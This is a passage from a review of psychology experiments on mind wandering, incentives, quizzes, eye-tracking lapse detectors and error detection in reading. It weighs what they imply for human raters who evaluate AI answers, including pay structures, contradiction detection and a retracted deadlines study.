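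More time on a page doesn't prove closer reading, but people with money at stake also solved about half a puzzle more out of nine. A one-in-ten chance of payment was enough, which is encouraging for employers because a lottery costs less than paying everyone. But the instructions explained how to earn the money, so people had more reason to read them than they would an AI's answer. The amounts were also fairly large, such as $2 per puzzle. Janas and colleagues cite an experiment in which high pay per correct answer improved scores on an IQ test but low pay could reduce them, so a bonus of a few cents might be worse than none.

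Real money also led more people to lie. In one task, people thought of a number from one to ten, saw a random number, and reported whether the two matched. A match earned $20 and a mismatch $10. If everyone had been honest, about 10% would have reported a match, but 19% did when the money was hypothetical and 31% did when it was real. Paying raters for saying they had stayed focused, or for reporting their own lapses, would probably lead to false reports as well.

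### Targets and feedback

Giving people a goal costs less than paying them. According to goal-setting theory, which comes from workplace research, people perform better with a specific, difficult goal than when asked to do their best. Robison tested this with the same reaction-time task. In the first experiment, students with the 300-millisecond target sustained their attention somewhat better than those with no specific target, but Robison did not consider the evidence strong.

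The second experiment, with 139 students, varied both the target and the feedback. Students with feedback saw their reaction time after every trial and their average after every block. The table shows what students reported at the thought probes, apart from outside distractions and a blank mind.

| Group | Focused on the task | Thinking about how it was going | Mind wandering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target and feedback | 23% | 39% | 24% |
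| Target only | 25% | 20% | 37% |
| Feedback only | 22% | 27% | 35% |
| Neither | 21% | 25% | 38% |

Feedback significantly reduced mind wandering and made students faster, while the target alone did neither. Mind wandering fell mostly in the group with both a target and feedback, though the test for a combined effect was not significant. But that group was no more focused on the task than the others. They mostly replaced unrelated thoughts with thoughts about how they were doing. This did no obvious harm in a task that only required pressing a key, but a rater who is wondering about their accuracy score isn't taking in the paragraph on the screen.

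Robison compared groups across experiments and concluded that showing average times after each block had helped, but showing the time after each trial had not. Raters might therefore do better with a summary after each batch of answers than with a verdict after every one, which would also give them less to think about in the middle of an answer.

### Instructions about what to read for

A reading goal, unlike a performance target, tells people which parts of a text matter. In a 1980s meta-analysis, Klauer combined 52 comparisons from 23 reports on the effect of giving readers learning objectives, directions or questions before a text. Readers learned more of the material relevant to the goal and less of everything else, and their overall learning improved slightly.

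Hamaker's review showed the same pattern for factual prequestions, but the later analysis by St. Hilaire and colleagues suggests that the harm is small. Still, raters told to check the facts in an answer could be less likely to notice that the AI had ignored part of the user's request. A general instruction avoids this problem because it applies to the whole text. Rothkopf's request to read slowly and carefully, for example, improved memory of the whole text.

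Klauer's analysis covers learning, so it doesn't show whether a reading goal keeps people's minds from wandering. A goal could improve learning of the relevant parts just by leading people to spend more time on them. If so, raters might skim the other parts on purpose, and a thought probe would not detect the skimming.

### Paying raters by the hour

None of these experiments compared hourly pay with pay per task, but pay per task penalizes careful reading if it takes longer. A rater who gets $2 per answer and spends six minutes on each earns $20 an hour. If the rater slows down by 40%, about as much as people did in the study by Janas and colleagues, each answer takes 8.4 minutes and earnings fall to about $14 an hour. A rater who skims and finishes in four minutes earns $30 an hour. The employer would have to add 80 cents per answer to make up the slower rater's loss. Hourly pay removes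 this penalty but doesn't reward careful reading.

Early release is hard to transfer to hourly work. The students in Seli and colleagues' experiment could skip half of a boring hour and still get full credit, but a rater who goes home early without pay earns less. With full pay, letting someone on $20 an hour leave thirty minutes early costs the employer $10, the same as a cash bonus, and saves the rater only a sixteenth of an eight-hour day. Raters who choose their own hours would have even less reason to prefer early release to cash. If early release depended on finishing a set number of answers, it would reward speed, just as pay per task does.

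A bonus for accuracy is easier to add to an hourly wage. The employer can base it on known-answer items, but then raters have an incentive to read only for what those items test. Varying the errors in the items, and sometimes including none, would make this less profitable. The experiments by Seli and colleagues and by Robison suggest setting a standard that most raters can reach, or paying in proportion to accuracy so there is no single threshold to miss.

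Introducing a bonus and later withdrawing it carries some risk. Schwab and Somerville describe an experiment in which some people were paid to play a game of stopping a stopwatch at an exact time. Once the pay stopped, they spent less time on the game than people who had never been paid. Reviews disagree about how common this effect is, and Pachai's students did not do worse after their payments ended. But the students came back only once, a day or two later, whereas raters might work for months with a bonus before losing it.

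## Trials that respond to the lapse itself

Quizzes, shorter screens and bonuses apply to all readers, including those already paying attention. D'Mello and Mills call such remedies proactive. A reactive remedy starts only after a reader's mind has wandered and is meant to repair the damage. If a rater is attentive for 70% of an answer, a reactive remedy could leave that 70% uninterrupted and take less time than regular quizzes. But it only works if someone or something detects the lapse. According to *Directing the Wandering Mind*, a review, proactive remedies avoid practical problems that still limit reactive ones. D'Mello and Mills suggest combining the two, since no proactive remedy eliminates mind wandering.

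### Paying readers to notice their own lapses

The simplest way to detect a lapse is to have readers notice and report it themselves. Zedelius, Broadway and Schooler (2015), in *Motivating meta-awareness of mind wandering*, tested whether money makes readers better at noticing their lapses. To discourage false reports, the researchers told most of their 136 students that an eye tracker could check the reports. The tracker was fake, built from part of a record player, a dark lens and a red light.

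Students read a children's story one word at a time and pressed a key whenever they caught their minds wandering. They pressed another key when the story stopped making sense, which it did 28 times because the researchers had swapped nouns between sentences. The nonsense continued until the student noticed it or five sentences had passed. Twelve thought probes also interrupted the story. There were four groups:

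- The control group had no tracker and no bonus.
- The monitoring group had only the fake tracker.
- The accuracy group could also earn up to $5, gaining a point for each report of mind wandering that the tracker supposedly confirmed and losing one for each that it contradicted.
- The self-catching group had the same offer, plus extra points for catching lapses before a probe did.

Zedelius and colleagues predicted that the self-catching group would report more lapses than the other three combined, but the difference was not significant. In follow-up comparisons, the accuracy group caught about five more lapses per person than either the control or the monitoring group. The researchers chose these comparisons after seeing the results, so the finding needs to be replicated.

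The extra reports could have come from better noticing, more mind wandering or false reports. The twelve probes caught the accuracy group off task about two fewer times than the control group, which is evidence against more mind wandering. The number of lapses the accuracy group reported also had a correlation of 0.75 with how much nonsense they missed, compared with 0.34 in the control group. If they had been inventing lapses, the two should have had little to do with each other. The correlation was 0.72 with the fake tracker alone and 0.53 in the self-catching group, where the extra points may have encouraged some over-reporting.

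One published correlation casts some doubt on the evidence from the probes. Control-group students who reported more mind wandering at the probes missed less nonsense (a correlation of −0.58), when one would expect them to miss more. If the researchers accidentally counted on-task answers instead of off-task ones, the accuracy group's minds wandered more than the control group's, and its extra self-catches might just reflect extra lapses.

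Catching more lapses did not help students notice more nonsense. The accuracy group missed an average of 1.2 of the 28 passages and the control group 0.7, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups missed so few that they had little room to improve, and students couldn't go back to earlier words. Zedelius and colleagues think self-catching might help more when readers can return to what they missed, as raters can.

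However, raters might not go back far enough. D'Mello and Mills cite tentative evidence that a lapse lasts 10 to 15 seconds, and self-reports suggesting that readers reread one or two lines after about half of their lapses. At 240 words per minute, a reader covers 40 to 60 words in that time, which is more than two lines of most texts. An employer could ask raters to reread the whole paragraph whenever they notice a lapse.

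### Questions triggered by eye movements

An eye tracker could catch lapses that readers don't notice. In *Zone out no more*, D'Mello, Mills and colleagues describe the first trial of a system that does this during reading. They trained a detector on data from 98 students who had read 57 screens about soap bubbles and pressed a key when they caught themselves mind wandering. The detector used measures such as how long the eyes rested on a point and how often the reader blinked, but not which words were on the screen.

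The detector was not very accurate. It flagged 72% of the pages where students had reported a lapse and 35% of the others. Since students reported lapses on 32% of pages, it would flag about 46% of all pages, and only half of those flags would match a reported lapse. Some of the false alarms may have been lapses that the students had not noticed.

In the trial, 104 new students read the same text. If the detector estimated a 70% chance that a student's mind had wandered on a page, for example, the student had roughly a 70% chance of then getting a factual multiple-choice question. Students who answered wrongly could reread the page before getting a second question.

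Half the students were in a yoked control group. Each was paired with a student in the experimental group and got questions on the same pages as their partner, regardless of their own attention. Any difference between the groups should come from the timing of the questions, since both groups had a similar number of interruptions and chances to reread. But this comparison can't show whether the system is better than uninterrupted reading.

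Afterwards, the experimental group answered 57.6% of new questions correctly and the control group 58.1%, so the timing made no overall difference. The researchers then sorted the pages by the detector's estimates. On pages where the control student seemed to be mind wandering and the partner attentive, the control student scored 49% and the partner 64%. When the partner seemed to be mind wandering and the control student attentive, the control student scored 57% and the partner 54%. This pattern would fit with well-timed questions repairing the damage from lapses, but the overall scores show no benefit, and the researchers did not report a test of whether the two gaps differed.

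Some students also told the researchers that they had started skimming for keywords likely to appear in the questions. When sent back to reread, many had just searched for the answer.

### The Eye-Mind Reader

Mills, Gregg and colleagues (2020), in *Eye-Mind reader*, tried to prevent this by asking for explanations. They used the same soap-bubble text, divided into 15 sections of three to five screens, and a similar detector. The system worked as follows:

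1. Each time the student turned a page, the detector estimated the probability that their mind had wandered, using eight seconds of eye movements.
2. At the end of a section, the system averaged these estimates. It never interrupted if the average was below 0.30 and always did if it was above 0.66. In between, the average itself was the chance of an interruption. No student could get more than ten.
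3. An interruption was a request to explain an idea from the section, such as when water will run through a sieve. Students had to type the explanation from memory because the system stopped them from turning back.
4. The system compared the wording with five model answers, allowing for synonyms and adding credit for keywords. In a pilot, its scores correlated at 0.67 with human ratings.
5. Students who scored below 0.30 out of 1 had to reread the section and try again. Those above 0.70 could continue, and chance decided for the rest, with lower scores making rereading more likely. After a second attempt, everyone moved on.

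This trial also had a yoked control group, whose members had to explain and reread the same sections as their partners. The researchers recruited 113 students and analysed 35 pairs who had taken tests both immediately after reading and a week later. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers, first for all questions and then excluding the 19% of questions about sections that came before a pair's first interruption.

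| Test | All: system | All: control | d | Later sections: system | Later sections: control | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, immediately | 69% | 70% | −0.08 | 71% | 73% | −0.16 |
| Inferences, immediately | 47% | 48% | −0.02 | 48% | 47% | 0.06 |
| Facts, a week later | 56% | 53% | 0.19 | 58% | 52% | 0.35 |
| Inferences, a week later | 44% | 39% | 0.26 | 45% | 39% | 0.31 |

The groups did equally well immediately after reading. A week later, the experimental group did significantly better, but only on questions about the later sections. Leaving out the early questions is reasonable, because both groups had received the same treatment up to that point. But judging from the averages, the control group seems to have done better on those questions, which suggests that chance differences between the groups were as large as the effect. Mills and colleagues had predicted a bigger benefit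 after a week, on the theory that memories need time to settle. I would still want to see the result repeated with more people and another text.

Mills and colleagues also found that rereading improved explanations more in the experimental group (by 0.14 on average) than in the control group (by 0.07). They take this as a sign that the system found and repaired gaps in understanding. However, the system sent students in the experimental group back mainly when their first explanation was poor, while control students had to reread whenever their partner did. The experimental group therefore had more room to improve, and unusually low scores tend to rise on a second attempt. Second explanations were about equally good in the two groups, at 0.47 and 0.46.

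Students got five interruptions on average and reread after about half of them. Each reread took about a minute, compared with roughly 26 minutes for the whole text. (The published table labels these times as seconds, but they only make sense as minutes.) Rereading therefore added about 10% to reading time, and typing the explanations took additional time.

### What the delayed benefit means for raters

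The Eye-Mind Reader's timing made no measurable difference immediately after reading, which is when a rater scores an answer. The questions and rereading may still have helped at that point, but both groups had them, and Mills and colleagues left out an uninterrupted group because they expected it to do worse than either. The immediate results give an employer who wants to interrupt raters with questions no reason to buy eye trackers to time them. Questions at points unrelated to the rater's attention would probably work about as well.

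Better memory a week later could help raters with the rating guidelines, which they may read once and then apply for months. The employer would also need only one set of questions and model answers for the guidelines, instead of a new set for every AI answer.

### Cheaper ways to detect a lapse

The eye trackers in these trials were expensive laboratory equipment. Webcams are cheaper but don't yet look like a good substitute. D'Mello and Mills report that when software used video of readers to judge whether their minds were wandering, it was right 58% of the time, about as often as untrained people.

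Detection also gets harder outside the laboratory. D'Mello, Mills and Hutt, in *Automated gaze-based mind wandering detection during computerized learning in classrooms*, tested a live detector on 39 students. It scored 0.40 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed lapses and false alarms, compared with 0.24 for chance. Hutt, Krasich and colleagues (2020), in *A Gaze-Based Attention-Aware Technology to Address Mind Wandering during Learning in Classrooms*, report that mind wandering fell after a similar system intervened. That fall is weak evidence on its own, because when a system intervenes at an unusually high estimate, the next estimate will tend to be lower even if the intervention had no effect.

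An attempt to stop reading early may also signal a lapse. In *Strategic Pausing in Digital Reading*, Hacioglu, Leva and Lee studied a prompt that asks readers who try to leave partway through a section to finish it. In a simulated version with 14 people, reading to a natural stopping point had no statistically significant effect on memory or attention compared with stopping early. A rating interface could show a similar prompt to raters who try to submit a score before scrolling to the end of an answer, but it would miss raters who scroll through the whole answer without taking it in.

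### Training and guidance

Readers can also learn to monitor their own understanding and respond when they stop following the text. In *Metacognitive Training Can Reduce Mindless Reading*, Klimovich and Richter (2024) randomly assigned 80 undergraduates to training in these skills or to a control training. Afterwards, the group trained in these skills reported less mindless reading and had fewer unusually fast or slow reading times, while the control group did not improve on either measure. The reading times help support the self-reports, since students just trained in attention may feel they ought to report fewer lapses.

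The results for comprehension were less clear. Comprehension did not change significantly after the metacognitive training but declined after the control training. The metacognitive training may have only prevented a decline caused by tiredness or harder texts. Such training would take raters' time once instead of with every answer, though the benefit might fade.

Klimovich and Richter also found that mind wandering was associated with unusually slow reading of a sentence, but not with unusually fast reading. An employer that flags only raters who finish too quickly could therefore miss much of the mindless reading. Flagging slow raters would also flag some who had only stopped to check a claim.

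In *Metacognitive scaffolding for digital reading and mind-wandering in adults*, Brann and Sidi (2024) had 210 participants, about half of whom had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), read a long text on a screen, write a summary, rate their mind wandering and answer comprehension questions. Some also got extra instructions at each stage to guide them. People with and without ADHD had comparable comprehension scores when they got these instructions, but without them, those with ADHD understood less.

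An earlier conference report by the same researchers, *Metacognitive Scaffolding and Digital Learning among Adults with and without ADHD*, gives more detail on a sample of 315. The guidance was for readers to skim for the main topics, write and answer their own questions while reading, and recall those questions and answers before summarising. It made almost no difference to how much their minds wandered, but mind wandering was less closely linked to poor comprehension among those who received the guidance. Writing and answering questions may have helped them recover what they had missed.

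Average comprehension was about 52% with or without the guidance. People with ADHD scored 50% with it and 46% without it, while people without ADHD scored 55% with it and 57% without it. Both differences are small and could be due to chance. If they are real, guidance like this would help raters who struggle to concentrate but slightly hinder the rest, so an employer might do better to make it optional.

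## Error-detection experiments

Researchers have tested few of the remedies directly on error detection, the outcome closest to a rater's job. Reading aloud and bonuses both helped people find more mistakes, but these were mostly mistakes in spelling, grammar or word choice, which are rare in AI answers. Raters more often have to catch false claims and contradictions, and people miss many contradictions even when they know to look for them.

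### Hits and false alarms

Researchers measure error detection by planting mistakes in a text, as Schad and colleagues did. These may be misspellings, swapped words or sentences that contradict each other. Planted mistakes are usually much more common than real ones. Two of the proofreading experiments below had one for every 20 to 35 words. A long AI answer might contain one mistake or none, and raters who seldom find any may search less carefully.

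Cambridge Assessment's *What impacts success in proofreading* covers 26 proofreading experiments, almost all of which measured speed as well as accuracy. Most of them timed how fast people read, but an employer would want to know how fast they find errors, to judge whether a slow remedy catches more errors than spending the same money on a second rater.

Counts of errors found also need correcting for readers who mark too many sentences. Suppose 20 of a text's 100 sentences contain an error, and a reader marks 12 of those 20 (hits) and 4 of the 80 clean sentences (false alarms). After the employer warns the reader to expect errors, the reader gets 16 hits and 12 false alarms on a similar text. The warning may have raised the number of hits only by making the reader mark more sentences.

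Signal detection theory assumes instead that every sentence gives the reader some sense that something is wrong. This sense is stronger on average for sentences with errors, but some clean sentences also seem odd and some errors seem fine. Readers therefore have to settle on how strong the sense must be before they mark a sentence, a threshold called the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′ (d-prime), is how much stronger the sense is on average for sentences with errors than for clean ones. It is not the same as the effect size d.

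d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.6) is 0.25 and z(0.05) is −1.64. Before the warning, d′ is 0.25 − (−1.64), or about 1.9. The criterion, c, is positive when the reader is reluctant to mark sentences and near zero when the reader is about as likely to miss an error as to raise a false alarm.

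| Invented example | Hits (of 20) | False alarms (of 80) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 12 | 4 | 1.90 | 0.70 |
| After the warning | 16 | 12 | 1.88 | 0.10 |
| Better reading, no warning | 16 | 4 | 2.49 | 0.40 |

The warning made the reader more willing to mark sentences but no better at telling errors from correct text. In the last row, the reader finds the same 16 errors with no extra false alarms, so sensitivity has improved.

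A lower criterion can still be useful. The warned reader catches four more errors but also raises eight more false alarms, which is a worthwhile tradeoff if someone checks every marked sentence and a missed error could hurt a patient. If each mark lowers the answer's score without being checked, accurate answers will lose points too.

### Warnings that a text contains contradictions

Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982), in *The illusion of knowing*, told 94 students that their texts could contain contradictions and asked them to find any. The students practised on an example first, and could take as long as they liked with the text in front of them. Each then read three texts, two of which had a contradiction between the last two sentences. In a text on politics, for instance, one sentence described frequent swings in public opinion, and the next explained "this stability".

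Half the students read single paragraphs, and the other half read the same paragraphs after two introductory ones. Glenberg and colleagues also varied the wording of the contradictions. Some used phrases like "this stability" to refer back to something the text had supposedly just mentioned, while others appeared as a new conclusion at the end of the sentence. The table shows the percentage of contradictions that students missed, calculated from the published counts.

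| Length of text | Worded as already mentioned | Worded as new |
|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | 11% | 32% |
| Three paragraphs | 36% | 62% |

When students missed a contradiction in the longer texts, they still rated their understanding at 3 or 4 out of 4 about three-quarters of the time. Glenberg and colleagues call this the illusion of knowing. They suggest that readers assume they are following a text until something, such as an unfamiliar term, alerts them to a problem. A contradiction worded as new information may not alert them, because they add it to what they know without looking for an earlier statement to match it with.

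A stricter criterion doesn't explain the extra misses in the longer texts. Students wrongly reported a contradiction in the last two sentences of the clean text 19% of the time when it had three paragraphs and 15% when it had one. Combined with the hit rates, these figures give a d′ of roughly 0.9 for the longer texts and 1.8 for the shorter ones. Adding two harmless introductory paragraphs cut sensitivity by about half, and many AI answers are much longer than three paragraphs.

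These results are discouraging for asking raters whether any two paragraphs disagree. The students had almost exactly that instruction, and the contradictory sentences were next to each other. However, every student was warned, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse they would have done without the warning. In two unpublished pilots with no warning, 92% and 95% of readers were confident that they understood a passage that contradicted the rest of a 1,600-word text. But the passage contradicted something the text had only implied, which is harder to notice, so the pilots are not a fair comparison.

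Readers can miss a contradiction even when they have the knowledge to spot it. Ellen Markman reports in *Realizing That You Don't Understand* that even 12-year-olds judged many essays with seemingly obvious inconsistencies to be comprehensible. When she questioned them, they remembered the information well and could draw the necessary inferences. They noticed explicit contradictions more often than implicit ones.

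Some readers also explain contradictions away. In *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, Otero and Kintsch had people read brief paragraphs with contradictory statements and later recall them. Those who missed a contradiction often remembered only one of the statements or neither, or came up with a reason why both could be true. Otero and Kintsch think such readers relied too much on their overall interpretation of the text or on their prior beliefs. In the medicine example, a rater could take in both the warning about aspirin and the later advice to combine it with the medicine, and decide that the advice must be about a lower dose. A remedy for mind wandering would not help that rater, because the rater was paying attention.

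### Reading aloud and changing the display

The most encouraging result for reading aloud comes from *Reading Aloud Improves Proofreading (but Using Sans Forgetica Font Does Not)* (Cushing and Bodner, 2022). In its second experiment, as described in *When Revising, Read Out Loud* (Nebel, 2022), people proofread some passages silently, some aloud and some in Sans Forgetica, a typeface with gaps in its letters. Each passage had one to five errors of grammar or word choice, of the kind that spelling and grammar checkers tend to miss. People did far better when they read aloud than in either other condition.

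The participants didn't notice the benefit, though. Both before and after the task, they rated reading aloud and reading silently as equally good for proofreading. An employer who made reading aloud optional might therefore find that few raters did it, and asking raters whether it helped would be a poor way to evaluate it.

Reading aloud is less certain to help raters find contradictions. Readers can hear a wrong word as they say it, but they have to compare two statements to notice a contradiction. Roberts and colleagues found that reading aloud improved memory for what a text stated much more than it improved comprehension, which suggests that the benefit for proofreading may not extend to errors of meaning. Each person in Cushing and Bodner's experiment also read both aloud and silently, so the advantage might shrink for raters who read everything aloud, as with mind wandering. Nebel gives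 no figures for false alarms, so people may have become more willing to mark errors as well as better at finding them.

The experiment did not test listening to a recording while following the text. A recording would match the printed words, whereas people reading aloud sometimes say what they expect to see.

Changing how text appears on the screen has less support. Sans Forgetica, a hard-to-read font, did not improve proofreading, which is one more reason not to give raters such fonts. Showing less text at a time doesn't guarantee that people will notice errors either. In *The transposed-word effect does not require parallel word processing*, Huang and Staub (2022) report that readers sometimes fail to notice that two words in a sentence have been swapped, even when the words appear one at a time for a quarter of a second each. Showing a whole sentence or more per screen might still help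 people notice errors, but the experiments on such screens didn't test this.

### Bonuses and higher pay

The largest experiments on error detection tested pay. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015), 1,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk proofread an article of 500 to 700 words with 20 planted typos. For each typo they found, they had to enter the line number, the misspelled word and the correct spelling. All of them had accepted the job for 50 cents, and the researchers then offered some of them different terms. The table compares three of these offers with the usual terms, under which a worker gets 50 cents if the employer accepts the work.

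| Offer | Typos found, compared with usual terms | Average pay |
|---|---|---|
| Extra $1 for finding 75% of the typos that other workers found | 1.3 more | $0.97 |
| Extra $1 for everyone | 1.3 more | $1.50 |
| 50 cents guaranteed for finding at least one typo | 1.5 fewer | $0.50 |

The bonus cost 47 cents more per worker than the usual terms, or about 36 cents for each additional typo found. Giving everyone the extra dollar cost about 77 cents per additional typo. Both payments raised the share of the 20 typos that workers found by only 6 or 7 percentage points.

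The drop with guaranteed pay may matter more to an employer. Ho and colleagues infer that workers on the usual terms try harder because they fear the employer will reject careless work. An hourly wage resembles guaranteed pay, since raters get it whether or not they find anything. An employer that moved raters from pay per task to hourly pay so that they could read more slowly might also need a check, such as known-answer items, to keep them careful.

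In a further experiment, Ho and colleagues varied how many typos workers had to find to earn the $1 bonus. Workers who had to find 25% or 75% of the typos that others found caught about one more typo than the control group, although the result for 25% fell just short of statistical significance. Requiring 100% had no clear benefit, perhaps because some workers gave up. Similarly, students in Robison's experiment who had a nearly unreachable target ignored the reward.

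The wording of the standard also mattered. To earn the bonus, some workers had to find five typos and others had to find 25% of the typos, which was also five because there were 20. The workers told to find five found 1.9 fewer typos than the percentage group. They didn't stop reading any earlier, so they may have searched each line less thoroughly. The percentage group didn't know how many typos there were and may have assumed that they needed more than five. An employer could likewise tell raters that their bonus depends on the share of errors they catch, without saying how many errors there are.

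The researchers offered workers a bonus of 5 cents, 50 cents or $1 for reaching the 75% standard. Workers found an average of 1.4 more typos for each extra dollar, but a 5-cent bonus on top of 50 cents made almost no difference.

Ho and colleagues counted only real typos, so their proofreading results don't show whether the bonus also led workers to mark correct words, though having to type the right spelling presumably discouraged wild guesses. Another of their experiments addresses this problem better by having workers judge whether the pictures in each of twenty pairs were identical. Ten pairs were, so calling every pair different would have scored only ten out of twenty. Workers who could earn a $1 bonus for getting 80% right did better than those paid 50 cents and those paid $1.50 regardless of their score. The bonus therefore probably didn't just make workers more willing to report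 a difference.

Bonuses helped with some jobs but made no significant difference when workers transcribed handwriting or recordings of people with heavy accents. Workers who spent longer on those transcriptions did no better, whereas in proofreading, workers found 0.42 more typos for each extra minute they spent. Ho and colleagues suggest that bonuses improve work only where extra effort does, and that employers can check this beforehand by paying a few people a fixed rate to do the job and comparing their time with their accuracy.

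An employer could run the same check by planting errors in AI answers. Contradictions would probably be like typos, because raters who reread the answer get another chance to notice them. A wrong dose may be more like a hard recording, because paying raters more won't help them recognise the mistake if they don't know the right dose and have no time to look it up.

### Deadlines

For two decades, the best-known evidence that deadlines improve proofreading was a 2002 paper by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch. In its second experiment, 60 students supposedly had three weeks to proofread three documents with 100 errors each. Those with weekly deadlines made an average of 136 corrections, compared with 71 for those with a single deadline at the end.

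These figures are no longer usable. The journal retracted the paper on September 2, 2026, as Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* (2026) reports. Days earlier, Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2026) had concluded in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* that someone had tampered with the data or made them up. The gap between the two groups was 2.5 standard deviations, larger than the difference in height between men and women. In the group with a single deadline, 18 of the 20 students each matched another student's exact number of corrections in all three documents. Wertenbroch, who says he never had access to the data, asked for the retraction.

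In *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance"*, Hyndman and Bisin (2025) repeated the experiment with 124 people and found no benefit from deadlines. They paid 20 cents for each error found and deducted $2 for each day a text was late. Some people had a deadline for each text, some chose their own, and some had only the final one. The number of errors found did not differ significantly between the groups. An earlier run with 120 people gave much the same result.

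Many people didn't do the work at all. The group with evenly spaced deadlines had the highest submission rate, at only 52% of the texts. The texts were computer-generated imitations of postmodern academic prose, which Hyndman and Bisin describe as frustrating to read. Under these conditions, results varied a lot between people, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit from deadlines. But an effect anywhere near the size in the retracted paper would have been obvious. Everyone received the same rate per error, so the experiment also did not test whether paying per error works better than a bonus for reaching a standard.

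Its most useful finding for an employer may be that people who found many errors in one text tended to find many in the others, with correlations of at least 0.79. People who submitted nothing scored zero each time, which inflates these figures, but the correlations were still above 0.66 among people who finished all three texts. An employer could therefore give applicants a few texts with planted errors and hire those who find the most. It may be harder to predict who will miss contradictions. In the experiment by Glenberg and colleagues, the students who confidently missed them did not seem to be a distinct group of careless readers, although this was hard to judge with only two contradictions per student.

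Among those who finished, people who said they had spent longer on a text again found more errors, with 0.27 more for each additional minute. Neither this figure nor the one from Ho and colleagues proves that slowing readers down would help, because conscientious people may both take longer and read better.

### Quizzes and readers' estimates of their own understanding

The experiments on quizzes in lectures and questions in texts measured attention, memory and comprehension, not whether people noticed planted errors. Quizzes could still help indirectly, because raters who learn from a question that they have understood less than they thought may go back and find an error they missed. Psychologists use "calibration" to mean how well people's estimates of their own knowledge match what they know.

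In *Enhancing Attention and Memory During Video-Recorded Lectures*, Schacter and Szpunar describe a 2014 experiment that used the same statistics lecture as the 2013 study by Szpunar and colleagues. High-school students watched the lecture in four segments and took a quiz after each segment, after the last segment only, or not at all. Just before the final test, they predicted their scores.

| Quizzes | Predicted score | Actual score |
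|---|---|---|
| After all four segments | 77% | 75% |
| After the last segment only | 60% | 50% |
| None | 78% | 48% |

Schacter and Szpunar conclude that quizzes improve calibration. The students with one quiz provide better evidence of reduced overconfidence than those with four. They scored about the same as the group without quizzes but predicted scores 18 points lower. The students with four quizzes predicted almost the same score as those with none, so the accuracy of their estimates came from learning more rather than from lower confidence.

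A single question near the end of an AI answer might have a similar effect on a rater, and would take much less time than several. We don't know whether the rater would then reread anything. The students made their predictions immediately before the test, so the experiment did not measure what they would have done if they could have reviewed the lecture. However, Schacter and Szpunar cite research in which overconfident students were less likely to restudy material when they had the chance.

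Raters also need to know which parts they have misunderstood. A rater who correctly believes they followed three-quarters of an answer still can't tell which quarter to reread. In *Inexpert calibration of comprehension*, Glenberg and Epstein studied something closer to this by having students of physics and music theory read 16 texts from both fields. The students rated their confidence that they could judge inferences from each text, then took a test. Across the two fields, their confidence matched their scores well, but the more expertise students had in a field, the less well their confidence matched their scores within it. Expert raters will recognise more false claims, but they may be no better than others at sensing which answers in their own field they have misread.

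Evidence on the remaining remedies is mostly indirect. The trials of early release, performance targets, questions triggered by eye movements and training in self-monitoring did not measure whether readers noticed planted errors. Zedelius and colleagues did, but their readers missed too few errors to show whether catching lapses in attention helps.

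## Evidence from online learners, surveys and crowdwork

Raters often work alone, for pay, with other windows open on the same screen. Many experiments on remedies took place in laboratories, where people have fewer distractions and may feel watched. Quizzes between parts of a lecture seem to work online, as Assadipour and colleagues found. But correct answers are now much weaker evidence that someone read a text, because an AI system can supply them.

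### Quizzes next to memes and TikTok videos

Chan, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *In-lecture quizzes improve online learning for university and community college students*, had 703 students watch a 20-minute science or technology lecture wherever and whenever they liked. After each of the first three five-minute segments, students either answered four short questions or looked at slides reviewing it. Some saw only the lecture, some had funny memes next to it, and some had TikTok videos playing without sound. Everyone took a test on the fourth segment and, a day later, another on the whole lecture.

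In *Taking intermittent quizzes reduces achievement gaps and enhances online learning* (Chan and Assadipour, 2025), students who took quizzes did better on both tests than students who had review slides, at universities and community colleges alike. With TikTok videos on the screen, the two groups did about equally well. The advantage of quizzes shrank because students who had review slides with the videos scored about 8% higher than those who had slides without videos, not because the videos made the quizzes less effective.

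*The Challenge of Online Learning* attributes the result to boredom. Students who watch a lecture and then see the same content again on slides may stop following, and the videos may have kept them alert enough to keep watching. Quizzes could work similarly. They did not reduce mind wandering in this experiment, but a broader measure of engagement statistically accounted for the gain in learning. If quizzes and videos both relieve boredom, students who already have one will benefit less from the other.

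This result does not justify letting raters play videos while they work. The researchers did not expect it, and the six groups averaged only about 117 students each, so it needs repeating. A student can listen to a lecture while watching a silent video, but a rater needs their eyes for the text. The videos were also easier to ignore than a message from a friend.

Chan and Assadipour stress that quizzes help only if students have to answer them, so a question that raters could click past might do little. Quizzes may also help some people more than others. Black students scored about 17% lower than Asian, white and Latino students without quizzes, but the gap was 3% and no longer statistically significant with them. The researchers regard this finding as preliminary.

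### Quizzes in a faster lecture

Risko, Liu and Bianchi (2024), in *Speeding Lectures to Make Time for Retrieval Practice*, tried to make up for the time that quizzes take by speeding up the lecture. They showed people on Prolific the statistics lecture from the 2013 experiment by Szpunar and colleagues, at normal speed or 1.5 times as fast. Half the participants got 110 seconds of questions after each of the first three segments, and the other half got none. Nobody could pause or rewind. They analysed data from 321 people in the first experiment and 312 in the second. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on the final test, where "new" means the questions on the fourth segment.

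| Version of the lecture | First experiment: quizzed segments | First: new | Second experiment: quizzed segments | Second: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal speed, no quizzes | 46% | 38% | 47% | 36% |
| Normal speed, quizzes | 57% | 46% | 58% | 49% |
| 1.5 times speed, no quizzes | 47% | 35% | 37% | 32% |
| 1.5 times speed, quizzes | 57% | 52% | 53% | 44% |

Quizzes raised scores on new material by 8 to 16 percentage points, and the benefit did not differ reliably between the two speeds. The quizzes took five and a half minutes in total, while faster playback saved just over seven. The fast lecture with quizzes was therefore about two minutes shorter than the normal-speed lecture without them, yet people learned more of the new material from it (d = 0.40 across the two experiments). In the second experiment alone, this difference was not quite statistically significant.

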